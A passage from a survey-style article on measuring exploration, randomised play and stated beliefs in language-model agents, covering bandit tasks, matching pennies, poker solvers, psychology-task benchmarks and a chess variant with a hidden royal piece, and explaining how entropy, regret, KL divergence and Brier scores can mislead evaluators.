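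The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, also tended to copy the most frequent action in its history, even if that action's reward was low. To isolate this frequency bias, Schmied and colleagues generated random histories, repeated the last action up to 100 times and measured the entropy of the model's next choice. Entropy fell as the number of repetitions grew, with a correlation of −0.67, and the model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time. The drop in entropy therefore reflected repetition in the prompt rather than evidence that the action was good.

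The largest model's entropy rose with the number of repetitions (a correlation of 0.61), and the model chose the most frequent action only 14% of the time. It still explored poorly, because it favoured the most rewarding arm among those it had tried. An evaluator who looked only at entropy might have concluded that the model was becoming suitably cautious.

Schmied and colleagues then tested whether the largest model would explore if it knew how. They told it to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. They report that 87% of its calculations identified the right arm, although the shares in their published breakdown add up to 90%. In 58% of all rounds, the model calculated correctly but took the arm with the highest score among those it had already tried. It calculated correctly and took the arm UCB would have chosen in only 22% of rounds. These two arms can differ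 only while some arms remain untried, so the model's failure to act on its correct calculations was largely the same tendency to avoid untried arms.

Reinforcement learning on bandit rewards reduced these problems in the two smaller models and lowered regret in both. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the share of arms tried fell at first, but after 30,000 updates it was 12 points higher than before training. When the history contained at most ten repetitions, the model chose the most frequent action 35% of the time, down from 70%, but it still chose that action often after many repetitions. Adding a one-point bonus during training for each new arm the model tried raised the share of arms tried from 50% to 70%. Making the model try every arm once at the start also lowered its regret considerably, which suggests that it could use information well once it had it.

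### Lower regret with more suffix failures

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on five-armed bandits in several ways and tested it in 64 runs of 300 rounds. The most successful version received a reward whenever it chose the same arm as UCB. It took the best arm in 85.7% of rounds, compared with 63.1% before training and 80.6% for UCB. But in 9.4% of runs it never took the best arm after round 150, which did not happen in any run before training.

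The other trained versions also had lower regret than the original model but more suffix failures, between 4.7% and 6.2%. UCB had suffix failures in 4.7% of runs (three of 64), so the evidence that training increased these failures is stronger than the evidence that it made the model more prone to them than UCB.

The model's written reasoning helps to explain why. In 98% of cases, the version that imitated UCB used a formula in which the total number of rounds $t$ had disappeared from the bonus:

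$$\hat\mu_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N_a+1)}{N_a}}.$$

In ordinary UCB, the bonus of an arm it hasn't tried recently keeps growing, so the algorithm eventually tries that arm again. Suppose B pays out once in its first four tries while A keeps paying out 60% of the time. With $C = 0.5$, UCB returns to B at about round 50. Under the learned formula, B's score stays at 0.57, below A's average, and the agent never returns. If B's true payout rate is 70%, it will start this badly or worse 8% of the time. The agent then has much higher regret than UCB in a few runs, but slightly lower regret in all the runs where B is worse, so its average regret can be lower.

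Other rewards can reduce exploration. In *Look Before You Leap*, a 2026 study of autonomous exploration, Qwen3-4B reached 28.5% of checkpoints while exploring text environments. After reinforcement learning on task success alone, it reached 18.8%. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model from late 2025, reached 89.5% without such training.

### Results from 2026

At least one much stronger model also committed early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (July 2026), Choi, Li and colleagues had GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B delegate arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, who were right 60% and 50% of the time. Over 30 runs of 50 rounds, all three models tended to choose the same helper almost every time, and in many runs it was the worse one. Fifty rounds are too few to identify the better helper reliably, since even with 25 tries of each, the standard error of the difference is larger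 than the difference. The models' mistake was to stop testing after the first few rounds, when they had even less evidence.

Pooled entropy would be especially misleading here. If an agent always chooses one helper in half the runs and the other in the rest, its choices look evenly random when the evaluator pools the runs, although it never explored in any run.

In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in search tasks, where only the best result counts. In one task, the agent uncovered rewards along the branches of a tree, and some branches started well but did not lead to high rewards. With 36 queries and without its reasoning mode, GPT-5 found 58% of the highest possible reward, compared with 94% for a simple heuristic. Splitting the same number of queries among several independent attempts improved the models' results, apparently because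 starting again let them leave the branch they had committed to. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that splitting queries this way cannot help an optimal searcher.

Regret can also make an agent look better at exploring than it is. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, August 2026) used three-armed bandits with fixed payoffs, so trying each arm once was enough to find the best. It scaled regret so that always taking the worst arm gave 1. When the arms had meaningless labels, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a regret of 0.15 to 0.16, about the same as UCB. When the labels correctly ranked the arms from "Highest" to "Lowest", Qwen3's regret fell to between 0 and 0.03, because it took the arm labelled "Highest" from the start instead of exploring. Swapping the labels of the best and worst arms raised its regret to between 0.71 and 0.90.

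Gemini was much less sensitive, with a regret of 0.17 to 0.27 under the swapped ranking. But in a clothing recommendation task, misleading product descriptions raised its regret to 0.56. Each result comes from ten runs.

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, October 2026) tested whether models divide a limited number of noisy measurements sensibly between new candidates and repeat tests. In its simulated laboratory, the agent had 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 four-letter strings, most of which did not work at all. The agent was scored only on the true value of its final choice, so testing a poor candidate carried no penalty beyond the measurement used.

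Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14% of its measurements for repeat tests, GPT-6.1 Sol used 44%, Claude Opus 4.7 used 75%, DeepSeek V3.1 used 91% and Gemini 2.5 Flash used 94%. On an artificial set of candidates whose best value was 8.76, all five ended with nearly the same result, between 7.62 and 7.76. A simple rule that made small changes to its best candidate and used 24% of its measurements for repeats reached 7.87.

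Karim and Keon split each agent's loss into two parts to find out why such different behaviour gave similar scores. Exploration loss is the difference in value between the best of all candidates and the best one that the agent tested. Selection loss is the difference between the best one it tested and the one it finally chose. The three models that repeated most lost almost nothing through selection but 0.94 to 1.04 points through exploration, compared with 0.67 for the simple rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the rule but lost 0.38 points through selection, compared with the rule's 0.23, because it often relied on a single lucky reading.

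When Karim and Keon gave the three models a list of untried candidates, all three repeated fewer tests. On data from a real protein, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 had tried an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates without the list. With it, their final choices closed most of the gap to the simple rule. These models had kept testing the same candidates largely because they could not think of new ones that worked. This difficulty does not arise in an ordinary bandit task, where the prompt names every arm.

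## Poker and psychology tasks with a random reference policy

Unlike a slot machine, an opponent can exploit an agent whose next move is predictable. In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same moment. One player, the matcher, wins if the choices are the same, and the other wins if they differ. If the matcher always chooses heads, an opponent who notices can win every round by choosing tails.

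### Why an equilibrium can require randomising

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, gave language models a version with unequal stakes. The matcher wins or loses 1.50 dollars after choosing heads, and wins or loses 1 dollar after choosing tails. If the matcher chooses heads with probability $p$, its expected winnings are

$$1.5p - (1-p) = 2.5p - 1 \quad\text{against heads,}\qquad 1 - 2.5p \quad\text{against tails.}$$

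An opponent who knows $p$ will pick whichever of heads or tails is worse for the matcher, so the matcher's expected loss is $|2.5p-1|$, which is zero only at $p = 0.4$. The policy with $p = 0.4$ is a mixed strategy, meaning that it gives more than one action a positive probability. It is also the matcher's half of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The opponent's half is to choose heads 50% of the time.

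| Matcher's chance of heads | Entropy (bits) | JSD from equilibrium (bits) | Most likely action | Expected loss to an opponent who knows the policy (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.24 | Tails | 1.00 |
| 40% (equilibrium) | 0.97 | 0 | Tails | 0 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.01 | Tie | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 0.03 | Heads | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.40 | Heads | 1.50 |

A matcher who always chooses tails agrees with the equilibrium on the most likely action but still loses a dollar a round. This policy has zero entropy, which is ideal in a maze without loops but an error here. A matcher who chooses heads 60% of the time has the same entropy as the equilibrium but loses 50 cents a round, so the right entropy isn't enough either.

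Regret calculated against a fixed equilibrium opponent does not detect any of these errors. If the opponent chooses heads half the time, both of the matcher's actions have an average payoff of zero, so every policy in the table has zero regret. In any mixed equilibrium, the actions a player mixes have equal expected payoffs, because otherwise the player would gain by using the better one more often. An agent in a maze can divide its choices among equally good moves in any proportion without doing worse, but in a game the proportions matter once the opponent adapts. Game theorists therefore measure exploitability, the amount that a best-responding opponent can gain.

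### Models asked for a probability

In November 2025, Yang and Zhang began with a simpler task, asking models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. They made 100 separate calls for each probability. When asked to answer "1" 45% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 2% of calls. It almost never answered "1" when the requested probability was below 50%, and almost always did when it was above. Raising the temperature to the maximum changed almost nothing, and the seven other models tested showed the same pattern.

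The step was stronger than the models' own preferences for certain words. When asked to choose "sun" and "moon" with a probability of 50% each, Gemini chose "sun" 98% of the time. When the requested probability of "sun" was 49%, it never chose "sun".

The models understood the task but still failed. In one prompt, a fragment of genetic material matched two genes equally well, and the counts so far implied that the model should assign such fragments to gene A 40% of the time. All five models in this test worked out this percentage but almost never chose A.

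The models behaved less regularly with three options. Yang and Zhang fixed the probability of "1" at 40% and varied those of "0" and "2". When the targets were 50% for "0", 40% for "1" and 10% for "2", the share of "0" answers ranged from 0% to 100% across five models, so some models did not favour the most likely option.

The models diverged further in games. In the unequal version of matching pennies, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 kept the step as the researchers varied the payoffs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 produced irregular curves that were neither steps nor correct. The responses became even more erratic when the researchers presented the game as a business decision. In this version, a start-up and a hostile incumbent each choose a luxury or an affordable product, and the start-up earns nothing if they choose the same one. Otherwise it earns 10 million dollars with the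 luxury product or 15 million with the affordable one. Choosing luxury 60% of the time guarantees the start-up an average of 6 million. In a published response, Gemini instead chose luxury because it reasoned that the incumbent would expect the affordable product and block it. This reasoning could continue indefinitely, since the incumbent could anticipate that choice and block luxury instead.

These prompts described a one-time game, in which an opponent can't learn from earlier rounds. A deterministic model is still exploitable, because anyone with access to it can run the same prompt beforehand.

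Asking for several answers in one call brought the average closer to the target, but the answers were not independent. With a 15% target for "1" and ten answers per call, independent draws would contain no "1" in 20% of calls and exactly one in 35%. Most models produced exactly one far too often, and Qwen 3 produced none in 98.8% of 1,000 calls.

Newer models behave similarly when they answer directly. *Do Language Models Mix?* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic's Haiku and Google's Gemini always chose the more likely of two actions when the stated probabilities were unequal. OpenAI's Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies. With a tool that draws random numbers, the three models chose the less likely action 179, 178 and 168 times out of 960, close to the expected 166. An evaluator would therefore find almost no entropy in these models without the tool and about the right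 amount with it.

A prompting method called *String Seed of Thought* (2025) tries to randomize a model's choices without a tool by having the model write a random string and derive its choice from it. But *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with the same eight characters, which biased the resulting choices.

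### Stated mixtures in poker

In no-limit Texas hold'em, players bet on hands made from two private cards and up to five shared ones. A player who bets only with strong cards reveals their strength by betting, so an equilibrium strategy includes bluffs and sometimes picks randomly among several actions for the same hand. Poker solvers are programs that approximate such strategies.

Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, tested whether language models could state the solver's mixture of actions for a given hand. They used six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, and ran two of the six at both low and high reasoning effort. Each of the eight configurations received 100 hands. The researchers measured error as the absolute difference between the model's stated probability and the solver's, averaged over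 the available actions.

They also trained a decision tree on more than 250 million solver decisions and used it to write short rules. Each rule contrasted a hand with others that the solver plays differently in the same public situation. The solver's mixture for the original hand stayed hidden, and the rule could not include any hand with a very similar mixture.

In August 2026, these rules raised agreement on the most likely action from 57.2% to 76.1% and reduced the average difference in probability from 0.211 to 0.100. When the model saw only the hand's route through the tree, without the contrasting hands, the difference was 0.173. Adding the raw numbers behind the rules produced a difference of 0.256, which was worse than giving the models no help.

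One hand shows how the two measures differ. The player holds a ten and a nine, the shared cards are an eight, a six and a five, and the opponent has just raised. A seven would complete a straight. The last row of the table describes an imaginary player.

| Source | Call | Fold | Raise | Average difference from the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 63% | 0% | 37% | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort, without help | 12% | 88% | 0% | 0.59 |
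| GPT-5.5, high effort, with a rule | 59% | 0% | 41% | 0.03 |
| Player who always calls | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.25 |

The player who always calls agrees with the solver on the most likely action, but its action probabilities are further from the solver's than the models' average without help. It would lose nothing against the solver's fixed policy, because calling and raising have equal value against that policy. But an opponent who knew that the player never raised with this hand could adapt.

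Wang and colleagues checked whether the improvement went beyond the most likely action. In the 230 cases where a model named the right top action in all three conditions (without help, with the route and with the rule), the average difference was 0.076 with the rule and 0.125 with the route, so the rule also improved the rest of the mixture. The rule helped less in the 342 cases where a model had named the right top action without help. It lowered the average difference only from 0.119 to 0.101, and in about a fifth of these cases the model then named a wrong top action.

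Many answers were also missing. With the rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort gave only 15 readable answers out of 100, and GPT-5.5 at high effort gave 29. These two configurations had the lowest average differences. However, the advantage over the route was almost unchanged when the researchers compared the same hands under both conditions, so missing answers do not explain it.

The models in this study stated a mixture but did not have to play it. A model that correctly states 63% and 37% might still call every time, as the models in Yang and Zhang's experiment did with simpler probabilities. Wang and colleagues calculated exploitability, or how much an opponent could gain, only for trees trained on two complete endgames, where it was about 0.35% of the pot. They did not calculate it for the stated mixtures.

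A model's actions can also contradict its reasoning in actual play. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a hand in which Qwen2.5-3B concluded that it should fold and then raised. All eight models tested, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, lost chips to equilibrium-seeking algorithms in both poker games. These are older models, and each match lasted only 100 games.

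### Entropy created by pooling states

Singla, Garg and Singh (2026), in *Poker Arena*, measured mixing from play itself. In June 2026, they reported on seven models, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, that had played 1,000 hands in 50 tournaments. The mixing score groups each model's actions by betting round and position at the table. In every group with at least ten actions, it takes

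$$1 - \frac{\text{number of times the model took its most common action}}{\text{number of actions in the group}},$$

and then averages over the groups. Singla and colleagues give 0.35 to 0.55 as the typical range for equilibrium play and regard scores below 0.30 as a sign of nearly deterministic play.

The groups do not depend on the player's cards. Suppose a player in one position is dealt either a pair of aces or a seven and a two, equally often, and can raise or fold. The next table compares three players.

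| Raises with aces | Raises with seven-two | Average entropy for each hand (bits) | Entropy after pooling (bits) | Mixing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.47 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first player never randomises and the third ignores its cards completely, yet both get the same score, within the range for equilibrium play. With $A$ for the action and $C$ for the cards, pooled entropy splits into two parts:

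$$H(A) = H(A\mid C) + I(A;C).$$

The first part is the entropy of the action given the hand, averaged over hands, which is the randomness that matters for mixed strategies. The second is the mutual information between the cards and the action, or how much knowing the cards helps predict the action. Pooling adds the two, so a player that always plays the same action with a given hand can still look unpredictable. A solver's pooled score also includes the second part, so a model can match it without mixing.

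In a summary table, Singla and colleagues call the score action entropy, but the formula uses only the share of the most common action. A player that splits its actions 50:50 and one that splits them 50:30:20 both score 0.5, although their entropies are 1 and 1.49 bits.

The tournaments contained too few actions to divide into much finer groups. The 9,115 recorded actions average about 1,300 per model, and there are 1,326 possible pairs of private cards before counting the shared cards and earlier bets. An evaluator could instead submit the same situation to a model many times, as Yang and Zhang did.

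The state may also need to include the agent's earlier actions. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, five models that could see their previous choices achieved overall shares of 49% to 55%, close to the 50% target, by switching actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. Pooled entropy would be about 1 bit, but for an opponent who remembered the last action, entropy would be between 0.08 and 0.72 bits.

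### People as the reference policy

Human choices provide another random reference policy. In *Mini-Psych-Agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) turned 25 psychology experiments into interactive tasks, including gambling, memory and bargaining. For each task, they trained a small neural network on human participants' choices to predict the probability of each possible next choice. They then scored language-model agents by the average log probability that this network assigned to their actions.

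With $\pi$ as the agent's policy after a given history and $p$ as the network's prediction of human choices, the expected score of one decision is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a) - \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)} = -H(\pi) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p).$$

The middle step adds and subtracts $\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$. An agent can therefore raise its score by matching people more closely, which lowers the KL divergence, or by becoming more predictable, which lowers its entropy.

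Suppose people choose A 70% of the time and B 30%. The values below are in nats, the unit Cao and colleagues use (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

| Agent's choice of A | Entropy | KL divergence from people | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.09 | −0.78 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| 88% | 0.37 | 0.09 | −0.46 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.36 | −0.36 |

An agent that goes from choosing A 50% of the time to 88% raises its score from −0.78 to −0.46, but its behavior gets no closer to people's choices. It then scores higher than an agent that copies human choices exactly, and an agent that always chooses A scores even higher.

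Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash without extended reasoning. Each model attempted every task with no memory and with each of four kinds of memory: the full history, the last six records, the six records most similar to the current situation, and summaries of past events. They used five random seeds per task, and each seed gave all five set-ups the same starting conditions. Scores were scaled so that 0 is random choice and 1 is the average score of people whose data the network had not seen. Memory raised the average score across 23 tasks from 0.66 to 0.89.

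To find out why, the researchers needed the agents' action probabilities, but the original runs had recorded only the actions. They resubmitted the saved prompt for each decision and read the token probabilities. The agents answered with a single number, so no prior chain of reasoning had pushed these probabilities towards 1. The analysis covered 180,244 decisions in 980 matched runs of DeepSeek and Qwen on 20 tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna's token probabilities were not available.

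The table shows how much each kind of memory changed the score, in nats per decision, compared with no memory. A negative value in the last column means that the agent's behavior moved further from people's.

| Model | Memory | Gain in score | From lower entropy | From lower KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Full history | 0.228 | 0.174 | 0.054 |
| | Last six records | 0.159 | 0.150 | 0.008 |
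| | Six most similar records | 0.143 | 0.183 | −0.040 |
| | Event summaries | 0.207 | 0.192 | 0.014 |
| Qwen | Full history | 0.158 | 0.127 | 0.031 |
| | Last six records | 0.117 | 0.099 | 0.018 |
| | Six most similar records | 0.095 | 0.115 | −0.020 |
| | Event summaries | 0.137 | 0.110 | 0.028 |

Lower entropy accounted for 76% to 95% of the gain with three kinds of memory, and for more than 100% when the agent retrieved similar records. None of the changes in KL divergence was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest, for DeepSeek with its full history, fell from 0.054 to 0.024 when the researchers used another estimation method. Memory clearly made the agents more predictable, but the evidence that it made them more like people is weak. The drop in entropy is not necessarily a fault, since an agent that remembers which option earned a reward has a reason to choose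 it again.

The human-likeness score can be badly misleading on the N-back task. The agent sees a series of letters and must say whether each matches the letter a certain number of positions earlier, which most do not. Without memory, GPT-5.6 Luna answered "non-match" 96.3% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on matches and on non-matches, was 49.7%, no better than guessing. With its full history, balanced accuracy rose to 77.5%, but the human-likeness score fell from −0.365 to −0.472. People scored −0.458, and an agent that always answered "non-match" would score −0.249.

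KL divergence does not reward repetition in this way. In the N-back task, it was 0.249 for the agent that always answered "non-match" and between 0.042 and 0.197 for DeepSeek and Qwen with memory. But a deterministic agent can still have a low KL divergence. Over the 20 tasks, a policy that always made the most probable human choice had a KL divergence of 0.130, slightly lower than any of the agents (0.136 to 0.241).

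Both measures also score one decision at a time, given the agent's own history, and can miss the overall pattern of its choices. In a task with two rounds of doors, GPT-5.6 Luna with its full history scored 1.25 on the scale where people average 1. It repeated its previous choice of first door 95.8% of the time, compared with 49.5% for simulated people. In another task, players earn more for each pump of a balloon but lose those earnings if it bursts. People pumped an average of 36.7 times per balloon, while the agents averaged between 1.5 and 5.3, depending on the model and its memory.

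## Stated beliefs in chess with a hidden royal piece

In a game with hidden information, an evaluator can ask an agent both what it thinks is hidden and what it will do, and score the two answers separately. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, August 2026) did this with a chess variant in which players can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece.

The game starts as ordinary chess. From their fourth turn, players may secretly transfer royal status to any of their own pieces without using up the turn. They must then make 15 more moves before the next transfer. Capturing the opponent's royal piece wins the game. A king that is no longer royal may stay in check, so a player who ignores a check reveals that another piece is now royal.

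The program logs every transfer and hides the log from both players. After the game, the evaluator can replay the log to determine which piece was royal on any turn.

On each turn, the model received the board, its past moves and the location of its own royal piece. It replied with a move and a list of squares where the opponent's royal piece might be, each with a probability. Any remaining probability went to the opponent's other pieces. The opponent was a fixed program that did not adapt to the model. Most results are for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, which played 80 games.

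### Two ways to score a belief

Capture-time scoring uses only the turns on which the model captures a piece. It compares the probability the model gave to the captured piece's square with whether that piece was royal. Every-turn scoring uses all the squares the model named on every turn with a readable reply. Joshi compared both with a uniform guess, which divides the probability equally among the opponent's remaining pieces.

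If the model gives a square a 0.8 probability of holding the royal piece and then captures an ordinary piece there, its squared error is 0.64. With 12 pieces left, a uniform guess would give the square a probability of 0.083 and have a squared error of 0.007.

In the first batch of games, Flash-Lite made 22 captures on squares to which it had given at least a 0.5 probability of holding the royal piece. None of the captured pieces was royal. In a second batch, one of 40 such captures took the royal piece. The model's Brier score at captures was 0.1445, compared with 0.0203 for the uniform guess, and the ratio between the two scores was about seven in both batches. The high-confidence captures accounted for 99.3% of the difference between the scores in the first batch and 98.7% in the second.

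This concentration arises partly because the penalty for a wrong prediction is the square of its confidence. One error at 0.9 confidence therefore adds as much to the total penalty as 81 errors at 0.1.

The rules also make correct captures rare. Ordinary chess rules protect the king from capture while it is royal, so a capture can be correct only after a transfer. A correct capture also ends the game, so a game can contain many wrong captures but at most one correct one. Joshi adds that a piece the model can capture is less likely to be royal. The uniform guess doesn't account for any of this, but its probabilities are so low that its score suffers little. If about 12 pieces were left on average, its score of 0.0203 implies that only 1.6% of all captures hit the royal piece. Flash-Lite's high-confidence captures were right at the same rate (1 in 62), so its confidence apparently didn't help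 predict which captures would succeed.

None of the predictors Joshi tested, including one with access to the game's internal state, reliably beat the uniform guess against this opponent. The low hit rate is therefore weak evidence that the model missed something it could have worked out. But the model's high probabilities are still unjustified, because a calibrated player gives every square a low probability when the location is that hard to infer.

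### Errors that an average can hide

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 predictions, of which 50 come just before a capture.

| Predictions | Number | Mean confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other turns | 950 | 0.10 | 10% | 0 |
| Captures | 50 | 0.90 | 0% | 0.90 |

The ECE over all 1,000 predictions is $0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.045$, which looks good. But if a program let the agent act without supervision whenever its confidence exceeded 0.8, all of those actions would be mistakes.

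Something similar happened in an early version of Joshi's own analysis, which pooled all turns and put Flash-Lite level with the uniform guess. But in the opening turns no one can have transferred royal status yet, so a model that knows the rules can be certain that the king is royal, while the uniform guess spreads its probability over all 16 pieces. Without those turns, Flash-Lite's Brier score was worse than that of the uniform guess by 0.059 in the first batch and 0.070 in the second. When Joshi also left out the next few moves, the difference grew to between 0.098 and 0.112.

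At captures, where overconfidence could do harm, the difference was only slightly larger, at 0.124. This suggests that Flash-Lite was overconfident through most of the game and not especially at captures, though the comparison is rough because the two scores cover different sets of squares.

Flash-Lite is also badly calibrated outside games. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Flash-Lite's accuracy had little relationship to its stated confidence, and its Brier score was worse than a random baseline in every question category.

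Joshi argues that general miscalibration would have spread the errors evenly instead of concentrating them in high-confidence captures. This argument is weak because Flash-Lite's stated probabilities in *ConfidenceBench* clustered near 25% or between 80% and 100%. A model that answers this way will have most of its squared error at high confidence in any task where it is often wrong.

### Other models and a larger reasoning budget

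Joshi also counted high-confidence captures for three other models, one of them with two limits on the length of its output.

| Model | Token limit | Correct captures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4,096 | 1 of 62 | 1.6% | 0.3–8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 4,096 | 2 of 14 | 14.3% | 4.0–39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4,096 | 7 of 24 | 29.2% | 14.9–49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16,384 | 4 of 10 | 40.0% | 16.8–68.7% |
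| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,096 | 4 of 8 | 50.0% | 21.5–78.5% |

Flash-Lite's interval lies entirely below those of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the most extreme result probably does not apply to stronger models. The other four intervals overlap widely. Quadrupling the token limit raised Gemini 3 Flash's rate by 11 points, but there were only 10 captures at the higher limit, so the increase could easily be due to chance. The intervals are probably too narrow, because several captures can come from the same game and reflect the same mistaken belief.

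Beliefs with a 50% hit rate might be well calibrated if their stated probabilities were close to 0.5, but the comparison includes only the hit rates. Joshi did the every-turn analysis only for Flash-Lite.

Unreadable replies are another problem. Flash-Lite gave a valid move and a valid set of probabilities on 85.6% of its first 25 turns but only 47.8% of the next 25. In ordinary chess with the same reply format, the rate fell from 85.8% to 65.7%, so game length explains only part of the decline. The late-game scores therefore leave out about half of the turns, possibly the ones the model handled worst.

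All these results come from one author, who also designed the game, and from one fixed opponent.

### Winning with a wrong belief

In one game, Flash-Lite gave probabilities of 70% and 20% to two squares and nothing to a third. It then captured a piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was royal, so the model won. An evaluator who recorded only wins would have counted this as a success.

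Overall, Flash-Lite's captures had little connection to its stated beliefs. Joshi looked at 91 captures where the model had named at least two squares on the same turn. The capture was on one of the named squares in 26.4% of these, about as often as expected by chance (29.2%). The model could list only a few squares, so omitting one doesn't prove that it had ruled that square out. But the result makes it doubtful that the high-confidence captures were attempts to take the royal piece. Many may have been ordinary captures that happened to land on a square the model had named.

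Ordinary performance measures can diverge widely from the quality of a model's stated beliefs. With its reasoning switched off, DeepSeek V4 Flash made only legal moves and cost about 28 times less per game than with reasoning, but only 3.8% of its replies contained valid probabilities. Joshi calls this the worst belief quality in the study, although this percentage measures whether the model stated a belief in the required form, not whether the belief was accurate.

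### Beliefs and best responses in simpler games

Chess is too complex for an evaluator to calculate the best move for a given belief, but this is possible in smaller games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, May 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B in three kinds of game. In the first, the model repeatedly chose A or B against an opponent who picked at random with fixed probabilities. The second was three-player Kuhn poker, in which each player holds one card. The third was The Chameleon, a party game in which one player must hide that they don't know the secret word.

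Sobotka and colleagues also used probes to decode beliefs from the models' activations, much as Okcu and colleagues did in the key-and-door grid world. In four of five tests, the decoded beliefs were more accurate than the ones the models stated.

In the A-or-B games, the best response to a belief about the opponent is the action with the highest expected payoff under that belief. Always playing the best response to the decoded belief would have earned a higher payoff than the model's own policy in about 95% of games. This percentage includes tiny gains, since an agent that picks the better action 90% of the time would still gain by always picking it. But the average shortfall was large, with Llama's own play covering only 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play.

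It is less clear that the models had worked out the beliefs they failed to use, because a simple linear predictor trained on the raw game history estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did. The result may therefore show only that a model would have done better by counting the opponent's past moves and responding to the count. This objection does not apply to the models' stated beliefs, and best responses to those also did better than the models' own play.

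Part of the problem was Llama's preference for the label A, which was unrelated to its beliefs. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B. It still preferred A when Sobotka and colleagues reversed the order of the options. An evaluator using token-probability confidence would have mistaken this preference for confidence in the move.

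The models also learned less from new evidence as a game went on. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and another 63% of the time. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds in favour of the second type should rise by a factor of $0.63/0.28 = 2.25$, whether in round 1 or round 15. Llama's decoded beliefs shifted by about the right amount at first but by too little later. By round 10, the correlation between the actual and correct shifts had fallen to less than half its initial value in all three models.

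In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain found a different error in the same Llama model. In two-player poker, its stated beliefs changed three to six times as much as they should have, and the changes were almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06). The model gave the opponent a 17% chance of holding a very weak hand when the correct figure was 66%.

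More recent models did better. In only 8.5% of two-action games, but 28.1% of three-action games, GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, would have earned more by responding optimally to its stated belief. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering, stated more accurate beliefs and showed little preference for a particular letter. Their updates still got worse over a game, but more slowly.

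A mismatch between a stated belief and an action is hard to interpret even when the best response is known. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, November 2026) asked three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters for a move and then, in a separate call that did not include the move, for a belief about the opponent's hidden state. Across five small games, the models put 39% to 53% of their action probability on best responses to their stated beliefs, compared with about 37% by chance. A model might have ignored its stated belief, or it might have acted on a different belief that it did not state. Joshi instead asked for the move and the belief in one reply, but the request for a belief may then influence the move.

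Kingston and colleagues also found that some agents chose the same action whatever the state. This happened in 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where the equilibrium policy varied. In such cases, an action may match the stated belief by coincidence.

### JSD as a test of consistency

JSD can also compare an agent's choices after different histories. In theory, the best action in a task with hidden information depends on the history only through the belief it implies about the current state, so two histories that imply the same belief should lead to the same choice. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, September 2026) used JSD to test this.

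One of their tasks was the Tiger problem, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward is behind the other. Each time the agent listens, it loses 1 point and hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Opening the door with the reward earns 10 points, and opening the door with the tiger loses 100. An agent that hears the tiger once, on the left, should believe with probability 0.85 that it is there. If it hears left, right and left, the right cancels one of the lefts and the probability is again 0.85.

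Suppose an agent listens again in all five trials after the first history. After the second, it listens again in three of five trials and opens the right-hand door in the other two. The policies are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.4)$, and the JSD between them is 0.24 bits. An agent whose choices depended only on its belief would have a JSD of zero, apart from sampling noise.

The Belief-State Engine is a program that calculates the correct belief and gives it to the language model in place of the history. Chattopadhayay and Halder compared an agent using it with one that saw only the latest observation and one that kept its own notes on its beliefs. All three agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

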